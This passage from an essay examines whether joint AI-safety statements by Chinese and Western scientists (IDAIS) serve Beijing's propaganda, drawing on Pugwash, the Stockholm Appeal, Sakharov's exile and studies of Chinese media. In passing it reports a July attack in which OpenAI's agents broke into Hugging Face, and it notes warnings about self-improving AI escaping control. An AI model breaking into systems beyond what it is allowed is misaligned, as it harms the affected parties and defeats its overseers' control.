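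If he is right, a Western reader who sees only the IDAIS statements could easily overestimate how much the two countries' worries overlap. The signatories publish only what both sides accept, so a statement on loss of control shows that some prominent Chinese experts fear it but leaves out that Chinese regulators spend more of their time on deepfakes of political leaders and on what chatbots say about Tiananmen Square.

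Chan overstates one part of his case when he writes that one does not see the founders of Chinese AI companies warning that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, which warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Zhipu, which Chan calls Z.ai, is one of the three companies he names as close rivals of the American leaders. A co-founder of another Chinese developer, Stepfun, signed in Shanghai. Signing a joint statement is still a public warning, though it takes less conviction than raising the alarm unprompted, as Sam Altman did in 2015.

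Some Chinese experts outside the dialogues also take self-improving AI more seriously than Chan suggests. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, told the WAIC main forum that July that AI in charge of its own training might "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He is not on any of the IDAIS lists from Ditchley to Shanghai. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which came out in the same month as Chan's article, also calls for vigilance about self-improving AI.

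Chan acknowledges that Beijing's views are shifting and attributes the shift mostly to events. Officials warned the public about OpenClaw, an AI agent that many Chinese people had downloaded and that could leak their data. Then Anthropic announced a model with much stronger hacking abilities, and an American security company built an experimental tool that could break into accounts on WeChat, which 1.4 billion people use. Chinese state media also widely covered the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

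The Hugging Face coverage helps explain why the IDAIS statements got so little. When an American company has an accident, Chinese editors can warn about runaway AI and blame the United States in the same story. A joint statement by Americans and Chinese contains much the same warning, but it calls on Chinese companies and regulators to act as well.

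## Evidence from Cold War scientists' statements and studies of foreign endorsement

Supporters of IDAIS cite the Cold War meetings between Western and Soviet scientists as a model. Those meetings also help in judging the harm from legitimization, because historians have read some of the Soviet files, while outsiders can't read what Chinese officials wrote to each other about IDAIS. The files show that Soviet leaders wanted propaganda from the meetings, and they seem to have got it mainly from public texts and friendly visitors. The best evidence that the meetings did any good comes from private conversations.

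### Pugwash and the charge of propaganda

The Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 led 22 scientists to meet in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. This was the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still exist.

The Soviet Communist Party supervised its scientists from the start. Bertrand Russell sent a draft of the manifesto to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. The Party's leaders approved his reply, which was cautiously friendly but asked for a meeting to edit the text (Fabian Lüscher, in Kraft and Sachse, eds., *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, 2020). Russell published the manifesto without that meeting, and no Soviet scientist signed it. Chinese scientists have signed all five IDAIS statements, so Beijing seems less worried about such signatures than Moscow was.

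The leadership also approved the Soviet delegation to the first conference. Three of its four members were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, officially came as a translator and aide, but also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Three years later he co-wrote a Soviet book, whose title means "Pugwash Is Peace", about the conferences.

Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation. He had met Russell in Wales the previous October. By Topchiev's account, Russell promised to keep disputed political questions off the agenda, but also asked him about Hungary, where an uprising had begun two days earlier. Topchiev said he could hardly judge, because he had no Soviet newspapers with him and the English ones contradicted each other. Xue Lan answered Senator Sanders's question about Chinese regulation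 more directly, but he also avoided the part that would have embarrassed his government.

The main attack in Washington was the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences* (1961), a 143-page staff analysis associated with Senator Thomas Dodd. It argued that Soviet scientists were captives of a political dogma who tried to exploit the meetings for their government, and that Western scientists, though they sometimes argued hard, "have not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts". Critics of dialogue with China still make both arguments. The subcommittee published a follow-up, *Pugwash Conferences Revisited*, in 1964.

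Paul Rubinson, who writes about the American side in Kraft and Sachse's collection, calls the 1961 analysis a smear. He says it relied only on favorable articles in left-wing publications such as the Daily Worker. Those articles show that communists liked the publicity, not that Moscow ran the conferences. But the staff were right that Soviet delegates were not free, and the archives have since revealed closer supervision than outsiders could prove at the time.

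Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the conferences for their first 16 years, gave the scientists' reply in a 1998 lecture. He conceded that a few Soviet participants "were obviously sent to push the party line", but said most were genuine scientists and behaved that way. The two groups overlapped, however. Topchiev was a real chemist and also a loyal, longtime Party member who reported to the leadership after his trips. Lüscher thinks such men were loyal to both their colleagues and the Party.

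The first conference produced a text that suited Moscow, because some of its points matched Soviet propaganda about disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a test ban could hardly avoid this, since the Soviet government was publicly asking for one too. The IDAIS signatories have the same problem when they write that people must stay in control of AI.

The Soviet leadership also valued Cyrus Eaton, the American industrialist who paid for the first meeting. He had entertained Nikita Khrushchev, and he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. A Soviet interpreter recalled in his memoirs that the leadership didn't take seriously Eaton's offers to mediate but wanted the propaganda benefit of his goodwill. The American organizers found him embarrassing. When he asked to attend a conference in India, one of them suggested inviting him only for the last few days, but they still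 asked him for $10,000 in 1967.

Western governments also tried to use the conferences. In 1963 the British Foreign Office asked American officials whether they planned to plant official views at a Pugwash meeting in Dubrovnik. But Western scientists could criticize their own side in public, and by the later 1960s many were doing so over Vietnam. Soviet delegates could not, so the published record became harsher on Washington than it probably would have been if both sides had been able to speak freely.

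### Whether Pugwash influenced arms control

The fullest case for the scientists' influence is *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University. Drawing on the archives of the Soviet Academy, the Central Committee and the foreign ministry, he argues that Pugwash and similar networks helped bring about arms control and disarmament by influencing the Soviet side.

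The debate over missile defense shows how talks between scientists could influence governments. If one country could shoot down most of the other's missiles, the other could no longer deter an attack by threatening to strike back. American scientists at Pugwash therefore argued that both countries should limit missile defenses. Soviet participants did not accept this reasoning at first, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them, as Evangelista recalls in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting these defenses. The scientists may have helped bring this about, since the Soviet side came to accept an unfamiliar technical argument that they had been making for years, but official negotiators had made the argument too.

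The nuclear test ban is a second example. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow and then told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a ban. Kennedy made him his science adviser. Wiesner wrote in 1987 that his contacts with Soviet scientists had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban". The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limited ban in August 1963.

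During the Senate hearings on that treaty, conservative senators said that the Soviet scientists in Moscow had lied to Wiesner while planning new tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in 1961, which supported the senators' distrust of the government, but the scientists may not have known about the plans. If so, they had sincerely passed on a misleading impression, and a Western listener would have had no way to tell.

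Many observers think the activists' influence was negligible and credit Ronald Reagan's hard line with ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, treats that view as part of a "conservative mythology". The explanations based on activism and on Reagan partly concern different events, since he took office almost 18 years after the test ban. Mark Kramer, who edits the Journal of Cold War Studies, called the scientists' goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided". If he is right, any influence they had towards that goal was harmful, but they may still have had some.

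Evangelista found one document particularly valuable, a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group on the group's first 15 years. But the group's head wrote it to persuade the government to keep supporting the group, so he had reason to exaggerate its results. The IDAIS organizers have a similar reason to publicize Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that governments have used their statements.

Wiesner learned what he did by talking to people, and the argument about missile defense took years of conversation. Lodovica Clavarino, another contributor to the Evangelista and colleagues forum, notes that Pugwash participants often chose to work without publicity. These successes are therefore good evidence for meeting with scientists from a rival state, but weak evidence for publishing joint statements afterward.

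### How the Stockholm Appeal differed

The Stockholm Appeal of March 1950 is a much clearer case of scientists endorsing a government's campaign. The Soviet-backed World Peace Council issued the appeal as a petition for an absolute ban on nuclear weapons. The United States had far more of these weapons at the time, so condemning them without mentioning the large Soviet army helped Moscow. Three months later, North Korea, a Soviet ally, invaded South Korea.

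The organizers claimed 273,470,566 signatures, including those of the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. The claim of unanimous Soviet support should have made readers suspicious, because a country's adults don't all agree unless they have little choice.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, Nobel laureate and communist, initiated the appeal. He was also one of the first two people to suggest that Russell publish a statement with eminent scientists, including Soviet ones. Communist involvement therefore doesn't distinguish the propaganda exercise from the more independent statement. Comparing who controlled each text is more useful.

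| | Stockholm Appeal | Pugwash | IDAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted? | A Soviet-backed council, before asking the public to sign | Scientists from both sides, at meetings that Western scientists led | Scientists from both sides, at meetings that a Western non-profit runs |
| Who could dissent? | Westerners could refuse; Soviet citizens had little choice | Westerners freely; Soviet delegates within limits the Party set | Westerners freely; Chinese signatories on technology, but hardly on the Party |
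| Who published? | The council and its national affiliates | The organizers, with separate Soviet books and articles for readers at home | The organizers, with Chinese universities reprinting the text |

IDAIS resembles Pugwash in all three rows. Its most important difference from Stockholm is in the drafting. A Western scientist who can change a statement before signing it can remove a sentence that serves a government, while refusing to sign a petition that millions of others have signed has no effect.

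Scientists who control the text of a statement can still be accused of bias. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling sent the United Nations his own petition for an immediate end to nuclear tests. *PRO-SOVIET BIAS* (1961), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that a Senate subcommittee later accused him of "consistent pro-Soviet bias" and said communists had exploited the petition as part of a Kremlin peace campaign. Communists may well have exploited it, but they could do that with any appeal they agreed with, whoever wrote it.

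### Sakharov's exile and the suspended meetings

On 22 January 1980, police in Moscow stopped the car that was taking the physicist Andrei Sakharov to work, and KGB officers got in. *The Exile of Sakharov* (1980), published in the underground Soviet journal Khronika tekushchikh sobytii, describes the arrest. Sakharov had helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and then become the country's best-known dissident. The authorities exiled him to Gorky after he spoke out against the invasion of Afghanistan.

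American scientists had to decide whether to go on meeting Soviet colleagues as before. Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, heard the news in China and dictated a statement calling the Soviet action "a challenge to further cooperation and an act of deliberate bad will", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientist says exile will hurt US-Soviet flow*. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientific Dissent* reported that 85 physicists from Harvard and MIT had sent the president of the Soviet Academy a telegram warning of serious damage to exchanges.

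The American academy then acted on the warning. Its council suspended all joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months, along with new projects, according to *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* in *Nature*. The first event affected was a laser conference in Arizona, to which the organizers had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists.

Some scientists disagreed with a complete break. Physics Today (1980) listed their reasons: individual Soviet researchers had no part in the exile, and Americans in Moscow could meet dissidents and see how Soviet research worked. Kip Thorne, a physicist at Caltech, continued a ten-year-old joint research program. The Committee of Concerned Scientists, an American group, co-sponsored an international physics conference in the Moscow home of Viktor Brailovsky, a scientist the authorities had barred from emigrating.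 Foreigners could attend it to support Soviet science without flattering the Soviet government.

The suspension also didn't end talks about nuclear weapons. In December 1980 the Party's Central Committee approved a visit to Moscow by the American academy's committee on arms control. According to the request, which the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) reproduces in translation, the academies had already met in Moscow in June, during the six-month suspension. The Americans gave up a laser conference but kept the meetings most like IDAIS, apparently because they thought the danger of war was too great to stop talking.

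If the academy had stayed silent, Soviet officials would have learned that they could exile a famous physicist and still receive American delegations at every scientific meeting they wanted. Suspending the meetings penalized those officials and made the academy's objection public.

It is harder to say whether the pressure helped Sakharov. He remained in Gorky until December 1986. Frank Press, who succeeded Handler, noted that Sakharov credited Western academies with his release. Sakharov knew more about his case than most people, but he may have given his supporters too much credit. By the time he was released, the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West.

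The Safe AI Forum is a closer parallel to the academy than an individual scientist, who can withdraw a signature but can't cancel a conference. The forum could postpone a dialogue if China detained a scientist such as Yao or Zeng. Governments can apply stronger pressure. Nine days after the arrest, two House subcommittees and a joint commission held a hearing. The published record, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, 1980), includes a congressman's remarks on a bill to limit exchanges. Scientists and governments can also apply pressure together. That December, Handler spoke at an intergovernmental conference in Madrid as a member of the American delegation. In *Statement by Philip Handler* (1980), he called it "a deep irony" that scientific cooperation was on the agenda.

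### How far the Cold War comparison applies

Chinese scientists also took part in the Pugwash conferences, which expected scientists to attend as individuals. John Krige notes in the Evangelista and colleagues forum that the Chinese government nevertheless kept political control of its delegation and used it to pursue state interests. This supports critics who doubt that Chinese signatories of AI safety statements speak only for themselves. But those events are decades old, and Chinese scientists now have many more foreign contacts.

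Both groups of scientists also left out sensitive political topics. Russell set aside disputed political questions so that Soviet scientists would attend, and the IDAIS statements avoid the subject of censorship. In both cases, the narrow agenda made the meetings possible and spared an authoritarian government some embarrassment.

The Cold War comparison is weaker as a guide to how scientists influence policy. The superpowers' governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded the right officials could help produce a treaty. Private companies build most advanced AI, so an official in Beijing who accepts a red line still has to make them comply with it. The IDAIS signatories partly allow for this by addressing developers as well as states.

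The Soviet and Chinese governments' interests also differ. A test ban was already Soviet policy, so every joint call for one put pressure on Washington while requiring little change from Moscow. Beijing has not asked for the foreign audits of its AI rules that the IDAIS signatories proposed in 2024. Chinese editors would also have to skip parts of the IDAIS statement from Beijing, whereas the first Pugwash statement was one that Soviet editors could gladly quote.

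Finally, IDAIS is more public than Pugwash often was. It produces signed statements that Beijing can advertise, and Wiesner's example suggests that the meetings alone would have produced much of the benefit.

### How Chinese media use foreign experts

The Cold War files show what a government hoped to gain, but not whether people at home or abroad viewed it more favorably as a result. Research on China comes closer to answering that question.

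In *Praise from the International Community* (2022), the media scholar Kecheng Fang studied how 31 major Chinese news outlets quoted foreign experts in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016. He searched for people with titles such as professor or economist and kept the quotations that reflected well on China, its policies or its system. He found 2,076 such quotations from 723 people in 67 countries. About 41 percent of the experts were American. The outlets quoted the Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz most often, 97 times.

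Foreigners who criticize their own countries are also useful to Beijing. Chinese outlets quoted Stiglitz on American inequality, and many of the quotations about Western problems didn't mention China. An IDAIS signatory who tells a reporter that American AI companies are reckless may therefore help Beijing more than one who praises Shanghai.

Editors also changed what the experts meant. Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, had argued that a modern state needs capacity, the rule of law and democratic accountability. The Global Times emphasized capacity and presented his argument as support for "strong government". In 2019 People's Daily went further and published an admiring article under the name of Jenny Shipley, a former prime minister of New Zealand. She said she hadn't written it. The newspaper had assembled it from an interview she gave two months earlier.

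Shipley had signed nothing, so refusing to sign is poor protection. Refusing interviews doesn't help much either because, as Fang points out, Chinese outlets can take quotations from the Western press. He suggests that scholars publish distorted quotations alongside the originals. IDAIS signatories are in a better position than Shipley was, since their original statement is already public in two languages.

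The practice continues. China Media Project describes how the Global Times recently promoted its own opinion survey with praise for Xi Jinping Thought from a former Egyptian prime minister and a Pakistani scholar.

However, Fang excluded natural scientists and engineers, the people most like Hinton and Bengio, from his data because Chinese media mostly quoted them to explain technical matters, without political comment. Chinese coverage of the IDAIS statements fits this pattern, since it mostly repeats the warnings. The pattern may have changed since 2016 as AI became a subject of rivalry between governments.

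Fang also didn't measure the effect on readers. He thinks Chinese readers trust a Harvard professor in People's Daily more than a professor from the Party's school with the same opinion, and he cites experiments in which people found the same message more believable when it came from someone with more expertise. But an expert may work for a government, and someone independent of it may know nothing about AI, so these experiments don't show that independence makes a message more believable. Fang adds that readers may stop paying attention to praise that appears every time the president travels.

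### Experiments on foreign messages

The experiments below measure effects on readers, but none tests a scientist's endorsement. The political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed 1,200 Chinese people anonymously to learn how foreign media affected their view of the government. In Asia Society's *How Exposure to Foreign Media May Strengthen Chinese Support For Their Government*, he said that critical political reports had more mixed effects than the authorities feared, and that other Western reporting might even improve people's opinion of the government. So a foreign source might help the Chinese government at home without praising China.

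Foreign pressure can also help the Chinese government at home. In 2011 Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan leader, while interviewers were conducting a national survey in China. In the following five days, respondents with above-average patriotism were 11.6 percentage points more likely to believe that China was democratic. This was a natural experiment, so something else might have changed that week. Few events annoy Beijing as much as a meeting with the Dalai Lama, so milder criticism may not have the same effect. Still, a paragraph on human rights in a joint statement might reduce the government's standing abroad but improve it in China.

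The Chinese government can persuade foreign audiences without borrowing anyone's prestige. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in 19 countries that used a representative set of the government's own messages. Of the people who saw them, 54 percent thought China's political system was better than America's, compared with 16 percent of those who did not. When people saw messages from both governments, the American ones were less persuasive than the Chinese ones. The critics' argument depends on audiences discounting what governments say, and these audiences apparently did not discount it much. But the messages were about growth and competent leadership, on which China has achievements to show. A claim to be responsible about AI is harder for ordinary people to judge, so they might rely more on who makes it.

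No published experiment seems to compare endorsements of the same text by foreign experts and by foreign governments, so the claim that Hinton's signature is worth more to Beijing than a minister's remains a plausible guess.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether joint statements make the Chinese government seem more responsible. To study American attitudes to China, one team has already built an imitation of the TikTok app and tested it with more than 8,500 participants. Some feeds included pro-China videos by foreign influencers, others included Chinese state media, and the rest included non-political videos. An experiment on joint statements could give every reader the same short text about AI safety and change only the signatories: Chinese and foreign scientists in one version, the Chinese and British governments in another, and none in a third. Readers would then rate how responsible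 they thought the Chinese government was. Half of the first group's copies could also mention the Chinese scientists' state posts, to test whether disclosing them in signatory lists makes any difference.
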